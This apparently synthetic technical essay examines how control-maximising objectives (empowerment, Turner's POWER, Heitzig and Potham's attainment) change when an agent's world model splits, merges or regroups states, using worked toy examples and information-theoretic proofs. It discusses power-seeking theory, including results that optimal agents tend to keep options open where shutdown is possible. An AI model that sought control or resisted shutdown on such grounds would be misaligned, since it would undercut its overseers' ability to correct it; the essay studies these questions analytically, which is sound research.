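# What a control-maximising agent's objective refers to when its world model changes

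## Background: world models, control as an objective, and what happens when the model is replaced

A control-maximising agent values control for its own sake. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on their likely results, including robots, programs and animals. Control means, roughly, how many different outcomes the agent could bring about. Since 2005, researchers in artificial life and machine learning have developed several formulas for measuring control, and some have built simulated agents that do nothing except move towards situations where their measured control is high.

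Counting outcomes requires a list of them, which comes from the agent's world model, or ontology. This is its description of what states the world can be in and how actions change them. An agent that learns will eventually replace its model with a better one, which may divide the world into different states. An agent with an ordinary goal, such as keeping the cat out of the kitchen, then has to work out what the goal means in the new model. It is less clear whether an agent whose only goal is control has the same problem, because control doesn't seem to be about anything in particular. No published work appears to address that case directly. The papers on goals and changing models deal with utility functions, which assign a number to each state of the world, and the papers on control mostly take the model as given.

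### A lamp, four commands and a light meter

Suppose a small device controls the lamp in a living room. It has four commands (off, dim, bright, and leave the lamp alone) and a light meter that reads dark, dim or bright. An agent's *interface* is its set of possible actions and sensor readings, so this device's interface consists of those four commands and three readings. The device cannot affect or observe the room in any other way.

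The agent's world model contains three *states* (lamp off, lamp dim and lamp bright) and a rule for each command. The "dim" command leads to lamp dim from any state. Leaving the lamp alone keeps it in its current state.

The room itself can be in far more than three situations. The cat may be on the sofa or under it, and the bulb's filament is slightly thinner than it was last week. The model lumps all these situations together unless they differ in the lamp's setting. This divides the possible situations into cells, each of which the model treats as one state. Such a division is called a *partition*. Merging cells is called *coarse-graining*. For example, merging dim and bright into "lit" leaves the model with two states. Splitting cells is called *refinement*. For example, "off" could be split into "off with a working bulb" and "off with a dead bulb", or equally well into "off with the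 cat on the sofa" and "off with the cat elsewhere". A dead bulb changes what the commands do, whereas the cat's position doesn't affect the lamp and no command moves the cat.

People constantly coarse-grain the world without noticing. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that we care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. A cleaning robot's world model could have a separate state for every arrangement of dust and contain nothing false, but almost none of those distinctions would matter to anyone in the house.

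### Ontological crises

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the standard account of what goes wrong when an agent's model changes. The agent starts with a utility function over the states of its current ontology, then comes to believe that a different ontology is more accurate. The old utility function assigns no values to the new states, so the agent's goal "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology". De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent can't plan towards its goal until it has settled what the goal now means.

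The lamp device can also have an ontological crisis. Suppose its goal is to keep the lamp dim, so the dim state is worth 1 and the other two states are worth 0. It then learns that the lamp has a sliding dimmer with a hundred levels, none of which is called "dim". Levels 20 to 40 could all count as dim, and the old goal doesn't determine whether level 41 is worth 1, 0 or something in between. The term covers both this kind of failure, where a goal has several possible meanings in the new model, and the kind where it has none. De Blanc proposes a method, which he calls ad hoc, for translating utilities from one model to the other.

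Humans have these crises too. The entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on the subject appeared, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of their motives no longer make sense.

De Blanc also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives. He argues that the set of possible sequences of sensor readings stays the same when the agent's theory of the world changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, has a goal of this kind, since it maximises the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc finds the solution unsatisfactory. The people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reading on a channel is only a proxy for that.

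### Control as a means and control as an end

Most writing about AI systems and power concerns agents that seek control as a means to some other goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies Markov decision processes, simple mathematical worlds in which the probability of each next state depends on the current state and the agent's action. The paper proves that in many such worlds, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Its everyday example is money, which helps with nearly any goal.

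When its model changes, an agent that values control as a means to a goal faces only the problem de Blanc describes. Once it knows what its goal means in the new model, it can work out the value of control. If the lamp device's goal is dim light, control of the dimmer is valuable only for producing dim light, however many levels the dimmer turns out to have.

The control-maximising agent has no such goal. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) connects its objective to the psychology of intrinsic motives, which move an agent without any outside reward, as curiosity does. The paper treats the need to be in control of one's surroundings as another such motive. In its simulations, an agent in a world of blocks rearranges them only because doing so raises its measured control.

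*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) opens with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even without a bottle to open, and the paper's explanation is that we value being prepared, which is a stand-in for the biological fitness that evolution selects for. Fitness might therefore explain why a creature comes to value control, but it plays no part in the creature's own calculations. The agent computes its control, compares it with the control it would have elsewhere, and moves.

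A control-maximising agent can seem immune to ontological crises because its objective names no objects. If the agent's ontology no longer includes lamps, the goal "keep the lamp dim" becomes meaningless, but "be able to bring about as many different things as possible" still seems to make sense.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a utility function that would suit every species, so that nobody would have to design a new one for each creature and task. They called the result *empowerment*. They stress that it does not depend on the task or on what the actions and states mean, and that it "applies to any sensorimotoric apparatus". In the 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues list its three defining virtues as being universal, local (an agent can compute it from the dynamics of its own surroundings) and task-independent. They say the same formula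 would handle the money in a bank account, the social rank of a chimpanzee and the sugar around a bacterium. They also write that an agent could change its body completely and still have a comparable empowerment value. The 2014 paper adds that a person who loses a leg or goes blind keeps their motives and adapts them, and that a good measure should do the same.

If the objective survives the loss of a leg, it seems a small thing to ask that it survive a better theory of physics.

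### Different according to what?

The word "different" is not yet well defined. Two outcomes are different if they fall in different cells of some partition, but nothing so far specifies which partition to use. With the same lamp, the device can bring about three outcomes if its model separates dark, dim and bright, and two if its model contains only "dark" and "lit".

Klyubin and colleagues in effect tested this, though for another purpose. Their agent lives on an endless square grid with one box it can push, and at each step it can move in one of four directions or stand still. In one version, its sensor gives only its own position. Its control, measured over five steps, is then the same everywhere, at about 5.93 bits, which corresponds to the 61 cells within reach. In the other version, the sensor also gives the box's position. Control now rises near the box, to as much as 7.79 bits, because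 walks that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. An agent that maximised this quantity would head for the box in the second version but would have no reason to go anywhere in the first. As Salge and colleagues remark, the added sensor information only lets the agent tell apart world states that its actions could already create.

The partition induced by an agent's sensor is arguably not arbitrary, because the sensor is part of the agent's body and therefore a fact about the world. This affects which version of the objective to prefer. But the argument doesn't apply to partitions that come from elsewhere. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a continuous line in steps of 0.2, while whoever does the calculation rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 the agent appears to have a choice of two outcomes, since a step one way rounds to 1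 and a step the other way rounds to 2. At 1.0 it appears to have none, since both steps round to 1, though the line itself is no different there. Salge and colleagues call the difference an artefact of the rounding, and say it would be genuine only if the rounding matched the true resolution of the agent's sensors.

Empowerment is universal in the sense that its formula applies to any agent and any world for which someone can write down probabilities. This does not guarantee that the formula gives the same answer for the same agent in the same world under two different descriptions. Salge and colleagues note that an agent computing its own empowerment gets only an approximation, which a poor world model can skew. That assumes there is a true value to approximate. There is one for control over sensor readings, because each sequence of commands has an actual probability of producing each reading.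 But control over the state of the world has a true value only if the world has a true division into states, which is a much bigger assumption.

### Three formulas for control

Three measures of control are precise enough to examine. Only empowerment was first proposed as something for an agent to maximise on its own behalf. The other two come from work with different aims and need some adapting.

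Empowerment borrows from the theory of communication. An engineer who wants to know how good a telephone line is can ask how much the sound at the far end reveals about what went in. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the signal that goes in, its later sensor reading as the signal that comes out, and the world between them as the line. Write A for the action, or for a sequence of n actions, and S′ for the outcome. Then

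Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here p(a) is how often the agent would use each action, and I(A; S′) is the mutual information between action and outcome. It equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), the uncertainty about the outcome before one knows the action minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. The maximum over p(a) is the *channel capacity*, the most information that a choice of inputs can reliably pass to the outputs. Because it takes this maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do. The p(a) that achieves the maximum is used only in the calculation and does not describe how the agent will behave.

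S′ can be the later sensor reading, as in the original paper (the sensor version of empowerment), or the later state of the world (the world-state version). The two versions can give very different values, as in the example of the unseen box.

In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one outcome, so H(S′|A) is zero and only H(S′) remains. H(S′) is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals log2 of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. On an empty grid, the agent of Klyubin and colleagues can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so the maximum is log2 5, or 2.32 bits, for one step and log2 13, or 3.70 bits, for two.

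The lamp figures that follow are new calculations from the published formulas and do not appear in any of the papers. The device has four commands but only three reachable outcomes, because leaving the lamp alone always has the same result as one of the other commands. Its one-step empowerment is therefore log2 3, or 1.58 bits. With a dead bulb, the meter reads dark whatever the device does, so empowerment is log2 1, which is zero. Salge and colleagues regard zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

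Now suppose the dimmer is faulty, and the "dim" command gives dim light half the time and bright light the other half. Counting outcomes no longer works, because "dim" and "bright" have become partly confusable. The p(a) that maximises the mutual information assigns probability 4/9 to "off", 3/9 to "bright" and 2/9 to "dim", so the unreliable command is used least often. The meter then reads dark with probability 4/9, dim with 1/9 and bright with 4/9. This gives H(S′) = 1.39 bits and H(S′|A) = 0.22 bits, so the mutual information is 1.17 bits. Since 2 to the power 1.17 is 2.25, the device has as much control as if it could choose freely among 2.25 outcomes.

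The next measure is called POWER, in capitals, and Turner and colleagues introduced it to analyse what agents with ordinary rewards tend to do. They start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives a number to every state. For a state s,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

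V\*(s) is the optimal value of s under the reward function R, which is the most reward an agent could expect to collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent had no control over where it started, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over a probability distribution of reward functions, which someone has to choose.

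If that distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then a state with no way out has POWER 1/2, the average of a single draw, so even an agent with no choices scores above zero. A state from which the agent can reach either of two states and stay there permanently has POWER 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Turner and colleagues calculate both values. When the lamp's bulb works, the device can reach any of three states with one command and stay there, so the same reasoning gives a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

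An agent that maximised POWER would still be control-maximising, because the reward functions that POWER averages over are hypothetical and none is the agent's own.

The last measure comes from two papers by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, who want AI systems to protect and increase the power of the humans around them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power by how many goals the person could attain and how reliably. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive nearly the same formula from a list of axioms. A goal is a set of states, any of which would satisfy it. Then

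Attainment = log2 of the sum over goals of (probability of attaining the goal)^ζ

The probability is the chance of success if the person were pursuing that goal, and the 2026 version discounts it for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, which lets the person reach any of four outcomes with probability 1/2, gives log2(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Applying the measure to an agent's own power departs from its intended purpose, though the formula can measure anyone's power.

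Suppose the lamp device has three possible goals, one for each state, and there is no discount for delay. With a working dimmer, it can attain all three for certain, so attainment is log2 3, the same as empowerment. With the faulty dimmer and ζ = 2, attainment is log2(1 + 1/4 + 1), or about 1.17 bits, which again matches empowerment. This second match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, since ζ = 3 gives 1.09 bits. If the only goals are "dark" and "lit", attainment is 1 bit whether or not the dimmer works, because the fault only confuses the two lit states.

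### What the formulas leave open

All three formulas are recipes with blanks in them, and a change of model matters only through the blanks it touches.

A change of world model should leave the list of actions mostly intact. De Blanc assumes that an agent's possible outputs and sensor readings belong to its body and stay fixed when its ontology changes. On that assumption, the lamp device has four commands whatever the agent's model of lamps, though a new model may well revise what those commands do. The assumption helps the sensor version of empowerment most, because that version is defined over actions and sensor readings, both of which stay fixed. It resembles defining a goal by percepts and invites a similar objection, that control over one's sensor readings is not the same as control over the world.

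The designer chooses the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent looks, and this choice has large effects. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that the agent's measured control ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits looking one step ahead and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits looking ten steps ahead. With a long enough horizon, the agent can reach any position from any other, so every position scores the same and the agent can no longer use the measure to choose actions. If a new model's time steps are half as long, the same ten-step horizon covers half as much time. De Blanc lists time steps of different sizes among the problems his method leaves unsolved.

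The noise comes from the world model, and empowerment over continuous quantities depends heavily on it. Salge and colleagues show that an agent that could set a real number exactly and read it back exactly would have infinite empowerment. A simulation without noise has no natural level of precision, so someone has to assume one.

POWER and attainment are the most exposed to a change of model because of their last blank. Turner and colleagues define a reward function as a list of numbers with one entry per state. When the lamp's model goes from three states to a hundred, a distribution over lists of three numbers no longer fits, and POWER is undefined until someone supplies a new distribution. This is de Blanc's original crisis, except that it affects the goals POWER averages over instead of the agent's own goal. The choice of distribution can also determine which states have the most POWER.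 Turner and colleagues note that a distribution concentrated on rewarding an inescapable dead end gives the dead end maximal POWER.

Goals that are sets of states are in the same position. Heitzig and Potham (2025) warn in a footnote that a family of single-state goals "would not behave well under world model refinements", and they recommend broader goals partly for that reason. Their 2026 paper requires every state to belong to at least one goal, which constrains the new model's family of goals but doesn't determine it. In its conclusion, they name the model's granularity and the choice of potential goals as places where such a system could go wrong.

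Empowerment has no distribution or goal family to replace, so the agent can immediately rerun the formula on the new model. In this respect it is better off than an agent with an ordinary utility function, which is undefined on new states until someone translates it. The danger is that the formula always returns a number, and the agent may rank situations differently from before even though nothing in the world has changed.

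| Left to be filled in | Empowerment | POWER | Attainment | Can a new model alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Single commands or sequences of n commands | Actions available in each state | The person's actions, with a model of how they would pursue each goal | The list of commands stays if the body stays; their effects can change |
| Outcome variable | Later sensor reading, or later world state | World states visited | World states that satisfy a goal | Sensor readings: no, if the body stays. World states: yes |
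| Horizon | Number of steps n | Discount rate γ | Discount rate, or the end of the episode | The number can stay, but the time that one step covers can change |
| Noise | Probability of each outcome given each action | Probability of each next state | Probability of each next state, plus human error | Yes |
| Distribution over rewards or family of goals | None | Distribution over reward functions | Set of possible goals | Yes, since rewards and goals are both defined on states |

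## Recomputing control when states are split, merged or renamed

A robot stands in a corridor between two rooms, each with two buttons. Once inside a room, it makes four presses, choosing either button each time, so it has 16 possible sequences. In the left room, the first two presses select one of four colours for a lamp and the other two do nothing. In the right room, the first press raises or lowers a shutter and the other three do nothing. Both rooms are deterministic, so the robot's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reach. This is 2 bits in the left room and 1 bit in the right, so the robot goes left if it values only control.

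The robot then acquires a better model of the shutter, though the rooms have not changed. The shutter has three small latches, and the three presses that seemed to do nothing each set one of them open or closed. Each of the two old outcomes is therefore eight states, and the presses select among them. The right room now offers 16 outcomes, or 4 bits, so the robot goes right.

This example is new, and its figures are calculated from the published formulas. They use the world-state version of empowerment, because a robot whose sensors can't read the latches would get the same sensor score as before. The *recomputed score* is the result of applying the same formula to the new model. Before debating whether latches should count, it helps to know which changes to the model can raise or lower the recomputed score.

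### Four kinds of change

A new model can *rename* states, so that every old state corresponds to exactly one new state, as when "red" becomes "about 650 nanometres". It can *merge* states, as when the robot stops distinguishing red from orange, or *split* them, as with the latches. It can also *regroup* them, so that a new state contains parts of several old ones. A model that sorted the right room's situations by the latches and ignored the shutter would regroup them, because "all latches open" covers some situations with the shutter up and some with it down.

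Regrouping states amounts to a split followed by a merge, so it needs no separate theory. The split divides each old state wherever a new boundary crosses it, and the merge joins the pieces into the new states.

A new model may also make different predictions. If the robot learns that the shutter jams half the time, its control over the shutter falls even though its list of states stays the same. To isolate the effect of changing the list, we assume that the two models give the same probability to anything both can describe. After any sequence of presses, the old model's probability for "shutter up" must then equal the total probability of the eight latch states that the new model splits it into.

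### The data-processing inequality

On that assumption, merging outcomes never raises channel capacity and splitting them never lowers it. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory. Write T for the outcome in the finer model and S′ for the outcome in the coarser one, so that anyone who knows T can work out S′. Then, for any choice of p(a),

I(A; S′) ≤ I(A; T)

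*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof. Take the information that T and S′ together carry about the actions, and break it up in two ways:

I(A; T, S′) = I(A; T) + I(A; S′ | T) = I(A; S′) + I(A; T | S′)

The term I(A; S′ | T) is what S′ adds for someone who already knows T. It is zero, because anyone who knows the positions of both the latches and the shutter learns nothing from hearing about the shutter again. That leaves

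I(A; T) = I(A; S′) + I(A; T | S′)

Mutual information is never negative, so I(A; T) is at least as large as I(A; S′).

Capacity is the mutual information under the best p(a), which may differ between the two models. Under the coarse model's best p(a), the fine model's mutual information is at least as high as the coarse model's. The fine model's own best p(a) can only match or increase that, so its capacity is at least as high too.

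If the new model only renames states, each outcome determines the other, so the inequality holds in both directions and the score stays the same. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that the formula for mutual information contains only probabilities, so the names of the outcomes don't affect the result.

The term I(A; T | S′) is also the amount a split adds, since it measures how much the new distinctions reveal about the robot's actions once the old outcome is known. With the shutter up, the latches reveal the last three presses, which adds 3 bits and raises control in the right room from 1 bit to 4.

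Now suppose the latches are loose. Whatever the robot presses, they settle at random after the last press, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. The 16 possible outcomes still give 4 bits of uncertainty, but 3 bits remain even when one knows which buttons the robot pressed. The score is 4 − 3 = 1 bit, the same as before the split. *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) states the general condition for merging without loss, which is that the merged variable must be a *sufficient statistic*. Here, that means it retains all the information the finer variable contains about the actions. With loose latches, the shutter's position is a sufficient statistic, so a model that ignores the latches loses no information about the actions.

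Many cases lie between full control and chance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The lever fully controls the light in the room at one end, chance alone controls it in the room at the other end, and the rooms between them mix the two. Every light has the same two states, but the mouse's empowerment is greater in rooms where the lever has more control. The robot's latches could vary in the same way. If each press sets its latch as intended with probability q, and otherwise does the opposite, the right room scores 1 + 3 × (1 − H(q)) bits, where H(q) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The right room overtakes the left when q is above about 0.83.

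Including something an agent can't influence in its world model can change its empowerment, so Salge and colleagues' remark that an agent can safely ignore such things needs a qualification. The remark is right about the cat in the next room. But suppose a hidden switch, which flips at random before the robot arrives, determines which button raises the shutter. Under a model without the switch, the shutter goes up half the time whichever button the robot presses first, so the robot has 0 bits of control. A model that includes the switch's position in the outcome gives it 1 bit, because the shutter and the switch together reveal which button it pressed. Yet the robot can't influence the switch, and it can't choose where the shutter ends up, because it learns the switch's position only afterwards. Empowerment measures how much the outcome reveals about the action, which isn't always the same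 as the agent's ability to get the outcome it wants.

Regrouping states can raise or lower the score. If the new model groups the states of the right room only by their latch settings, the score rises from 1 bit to 3 bits when the presses set the latches, and falls to 0 when the latches are set at random.

### Merging starting points and actions

Merging the states an agent starts from raises a different problem. Salge and colleagues consider an agent on an endless grid with four moves. If it knows where it is, its moves lead to four predictable places and its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict where any move will lead, and its empowerment disappears. Their earlier survey reports Philippe Capdepuy's general proof that, on average, an agent has no more empowerment when it can't tell its starting states apart than when it can. The agent loses no empowerment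 if each action has the same effects from all the starting states it merges.

A merge can remove the robot's preference even when it loses no information. If the robot's model had only one state for "about to enter a room", with left and right equally likely, the robot would compute a single score of 1.5 bits, the average of 2 and 1. No information is lost because the outcome (a lamp colour or a shutter position) shows which room the robot was in. But with one score covering both rooms, the robot would have no basis for choosing between them.

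An agent can also merge actions, for example by treating several sequences as one command that picks among them at random. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) point out that such merging can't raise the capacity of any channel. They also compare channels by the payoff that someone can expect from acting on the output. Merging outputs never improves that payoff, but in one of their examples, merging inputs raises it from 3/8 to 1/2, although the output then carries less information about the input. A channel with lower capacity therefore isn't necessarily worse for every purpose, which matters for POWER because it measures control by how well the agent could pursue different goals.

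### POWER and the chance split

We can apply POWER to the two rooms by using independent uniform rewards, as for the lamp, and letting the discount rate approach 1, so that only the state the robot ends up in counts. POWER is then the expected value of the best reward the robot can secure, which is k/(k + 1) when it can choose among k certain outcomes. Turner and colleagues use the same method for an agent that can reach three end states, or five once it has learned how to reach the other two.

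Under POWER, the left room scores 4/5, or 0.80, and the right room scores 2/3, or 0.67. When the presses set the latches, the right room's score rises to 16/17, or 0.94, so the robot's preference switches from the left room to the right, as it does under empowerment.

The two measures give different results when chance sets the latches. The robot can still choose whether the shutter is up or down, but each position now leads to one of eight states with separate rewards. The expected reward from "up" is therefore the average of eight draws. Such averages cluster near 1/2, with a standard deviation of 0.10 compared with 0.29 for a single draw, so the expected value of the better of two is only about 0.56. The right room's POWER has fallen from 0.67 to 0.56, although the robot can do exactly what it could before.

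This fall doesn't affect the robot's choice, because the right room already had lower POWER than the left. But suppose the chance split happens in the left room instead, where each lamp colour turns out to come in eight shades that vary at random. The left room's POWER drops from 0.80 to about 0.61, below the right room's 0.67. A robot that maximised POWER would now go right because of a distinction it can't influence, while one that maximised empowerment would still go left.

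| Version of the model | Empowerment, left | Empowerment, right | POWER, left | POWER, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Presses set the right room's latches | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Chance sets the right room's latches | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Chance picks the left room's shades | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The lower figures have some merit if power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The new model adds goals, such as "shutter up with every latch open", that the robot can't reliably achieve, so the robot does worse on average over the larger range.

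But by this reasoning, a robot that can raise and lower a shutter at will would count as powerless if its model also tracked enough vibrations in the latches. As the number of chance states grows, the right room's POWER approaches 1/2, the score of a state with no choices. This happens because each new state gets a separately drawn reward. If all eight latch states inherited the reward of the old state they came from, POWER would stay at 0.67, but someone would have to choose to assign rewards that way.

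With independent rewards, POWER has no counterpart to the data-processing inequality, since merging the eight chance states back into one raises the score from 0.56 to 0.67. Renaming states does not change the score, because a reward distribution that treats all states alike stays the same when their names are swapped. If a designer instead gave high rewards to particular states, those rewards would have to stay attached to the same situations under their new names.

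Attainment, Heitzig and Potham's measure, can fall even further. If every single state is a goal, ζ = 2 and delay is not discounted, the right room starts at log2 2 = 1 bit. After the chance split there are 16 goals, each attainable with probability 1/8, so the score is log2(16 × 1/64) = −2 bits. Heitzig and Potham warned about this kind of bad behaviour when they advised against single-state goals.

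### When the ranking survives

A control-maximising agent chooses by comparing scores, so a new model can change every score without changing what the agent does. For empowerment, this happens when every reachable outcome splits into the same number of new states and the agent can select among them. Suppose every outcome in both rooms splits into four, and the robot can select among the four with its presses. The left room then has 16 outcomes, or 4 bits, and the right room has 8, or 3 bits. Both have gained log2 4 = 2 bits, so the robot still goes left.

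The difference between the rooms is also still 1 bit. This matters if the robot has to choose between gambles, such as a door that leads to either room with equal probability, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which gamble has the higher average. The left room still has higher POWER in this example, but the gap shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05 because the left room rises to 0.94 and the right to 0.89.

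An equal split everywhere is a demanding condition, since there is no reason to expect a better model of shutters to reveal as many controllable details in lamps. Some equal splits are also impossible. If each outcome split into eight, the left room would need 32 selectable outcomes, but the robot has only 16 sequences of presses. It could reach at most 16 outcomes in either room, and its preference could disappear.

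A chance split does not change empowerment, so it preserves the ranking even when it affects only one room. It preserves the POWER ranking only if it affects both rooms alike. If every outcome in both rooms is split by chance among eight states, the left room still scores higher, at about 0.61 to the right room's 0.56.

### The ceiling, and how preferences disappear

If the agent takes n actions in a row and has |A| options each time, there are |A|^n possible sequences, so its capacity can't exceed n log2|A| bits, the number needed to identify one of them. For the robot, this limit is 4 × log2 2 = 4 bits. Capacity also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. *A General Formula for Compound Channel Capacity* (2016) gives the smaller of these two limits as the bound for a broader class of channels, whose exact behaviour may be uncertain.

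In a coarse model, the number of outcomes is often the tighter limit on empowerment. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) studies a test world with two states, where empowerment can't exceed 1 bit per step. The old model of the right room had the same limit, since no sequence of presses could produce more than two outcomes. Splitting states raises this limit but doesn't change the other limit, n log2|A|.

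Abel and colleagues prove a related limit for agents that respond to observations as they act. They define *plasticity* as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions, the reverse of empowerment. Over the same interval, an agent's empowerment and plasticity together can't exceed a limit that depends only on the interval's length and the number of possible actions and observations. The interface determines which actions and observations are possible, so a finer world model doesn't raise this limit either.

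The ceiling becomes a problem when the new states record everything the agent did. Suppose each button panel contains a memory chip that logs every press, and the robot's new model includes the chip's contents. In each room, the 16 sequences now lead to 16 different states, so both rooms score 4 bits and the robot has no reason to prefer either. A third room, where the buttons only add to the log, would go from 0 bits, the lowest possible score, to 4, the highest.

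POWER is also the same in all three rooms, at 16/17. Looking further ahead doesn't separate them, since a complete log gives every room n log2|A| bits for any n. A larger set of actions doesn't either, as long as the log records them all. The agent could restore its preferences by leaving the chip out of its calculation, but it would need a reason to leave out the chip and not the lamp.

A seeming improvement to the measure can cause the same flattening. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment counts only where the agent ends up, so it can give two states the same score even when one allows much more control over the steps along the way. They suggest measuring the channel from actions to whole trajectories, where the agent follows a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state. If we apply this idea to Klyubin and colleagues' endless grid with its pushable box, but let the agent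 choose any sequence of moves, its path records every move because each of the five actions puts it in a different cell. Its five-step score is then 5 × log2 5, or 11.61 bits, wherever it stands. An agent that could see the box would therefore have no reason to move, whereas under the original measure it would head towards the box.

Refining the world model does not always bring the agent's control score to the ceiling. Adding states that chance selects does not increase the score, however many are added, and noise can erase the record of the agent's actions. But if each new model in a series reveals more traces of what the agent did, the scores can only rise, and they all rise towards the same ceiling.

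### Classifying a change

Given an old model, a new one and a control formula, the following steps predict what the change will do.

1. Keep the old list of outcomes and recompute control with the new model's predictions. The result is the *fixed-partition score*. Any difference from the old score comes from changed predictions, not from the new list.
2. Match each new state to the old states whose situations it contains. If every match is one to one, the change is a renaming and the score stays where it is. Otherwise, mark which states have split, which have merged and which have regrouped. Do this separately for each situation the agent might choose, since a model can split the outcomes in one room and leave the other alone.
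3. For each old state that has split, take the actions that lead to it and compare their probabilities for the new states inside it. If these are the same for every such action, the split adds nothing to empowerment. If the world is deterministic and the agent can select among m new states inside every old one, it adds log2 m bits.
4. For a merge, apply the same test in reverse. Merging states that the agent could choose between costs it some control, and merging states that only chance distinguished usually costs nothing. For a regrouping, do the split first and then the merge.
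5. Compare the result with the two limits, n log2\|A\| and the logarithm of the number of outcomes. If several situations reach n log2\|A\|, the agent has no preference among them.
6. If outcomes are partly random, counting them won't give the score. Salge and colleagues use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for this case. It starts with every action equally likely, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average.
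7. For POWER or attainment, also write down how the new states get their rewards or goals. A chance split leaves POWER unchanged if the new states share the old state's reward, and generally lowers it if they get independent ones.
8. Rank the situations again. If the order has changed and the fixed-partition scores still have the old order, the reversal comes entirely from the new division into states.

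## Deciding whether the division into states is arbitrary

The robot in the corridor switched rooms because its new model counted every arrangement of the latches as a separate state. If its designer could equally well have left the latches out, the switch results from an arbitrary modelling choice. But the switch may be a correction if some fact about the robot or its surroundings determines which states to count.

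### One dead end or a million

Several people have raised a version of this problem with Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems. He responds in an essay published under his online name, TurnTrout.

One version uses a small diagram in which an agent can go down to a dead end or right towards three others. If the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, most reward functions make it best to go right. With independent uniform rewards the proportion is 3/4, because each of the four dead ends is equally likely to have the highest reward. But suppose the lower dead end is really a million states that happen to look alike to us. An agent that could choose among them would almost always go down, and only about three reward functions in a million would favour going right. If chance chose among them instead, going down would always be worth about 1/2,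 and 7/8 of reward functions would favour going right. (These proportions are new calculations.)

In the other version, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog's text in the state. As with the robot's memory chip, every state then has the same POWER.

Turner used to accept this objection and now thinks it is wrong. In practice, an agent's policy maps an encoded observation, such as a set of camera images, to an encoded action, such as a number sent to a motor. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, these two encodings and the part of the world they connect to determine the model, so nobody is free to add states to it.

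Turner's example is Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the rules stay the same but the score is ignored, and the player's last death leads to a permanent game-over screen, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts. A critic might say that the game-over screen is actually five googolplex different states, a googolplex being 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Turner replies that this is a checkable claim about the agent's encoding, and that it is false. A screen with 50,000 pixels in 16 colours can show about 10^60,206 different pictures, far fewer than a googolplex. Turner grants that if the claim were true, most optimal agents would die straight away.

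This is a good answer to someone who invents states at will, but it is less helpful when the encoding itself changes. Suppose the robot's camera is sharp enough to show the latches, but its software shrinks each picture before passing it on. On Monday the encoding therefore leaves out the latches, and the right room has two outcomes. On Tuesday an engineer removes the shrinking step, and the room has 16 outcomes. Both counts are facts about the robot, but the robot also needs to know whether Tuesday's count should replace Monday's, and knowing both encodings perfectly doesn't settle that.

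The argument also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant to what happens next. In a footnote, Turner says he thinks the same point holds for environments that the agent sees only in part. This is harder to defend, because the encodings determine what the agent can do and see but don't determine the hidden states, and many different sets of hidden states could produce the same observations.

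### Keeping only the distinctions that affect predictions

Perhaps the agent should count two situations as different only if the difference could eventually show up in its sensor readings. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) develops this idea for engineers who want to test AI agents in simulated worlds. A simulation for a simple robot could include the quantum physics of the whole planet, but the robot would never notice if the engineers left that out. It can only detect the probability of each sequence of readings given each sequence of actions, which we can call the *behaviour* of its interface.

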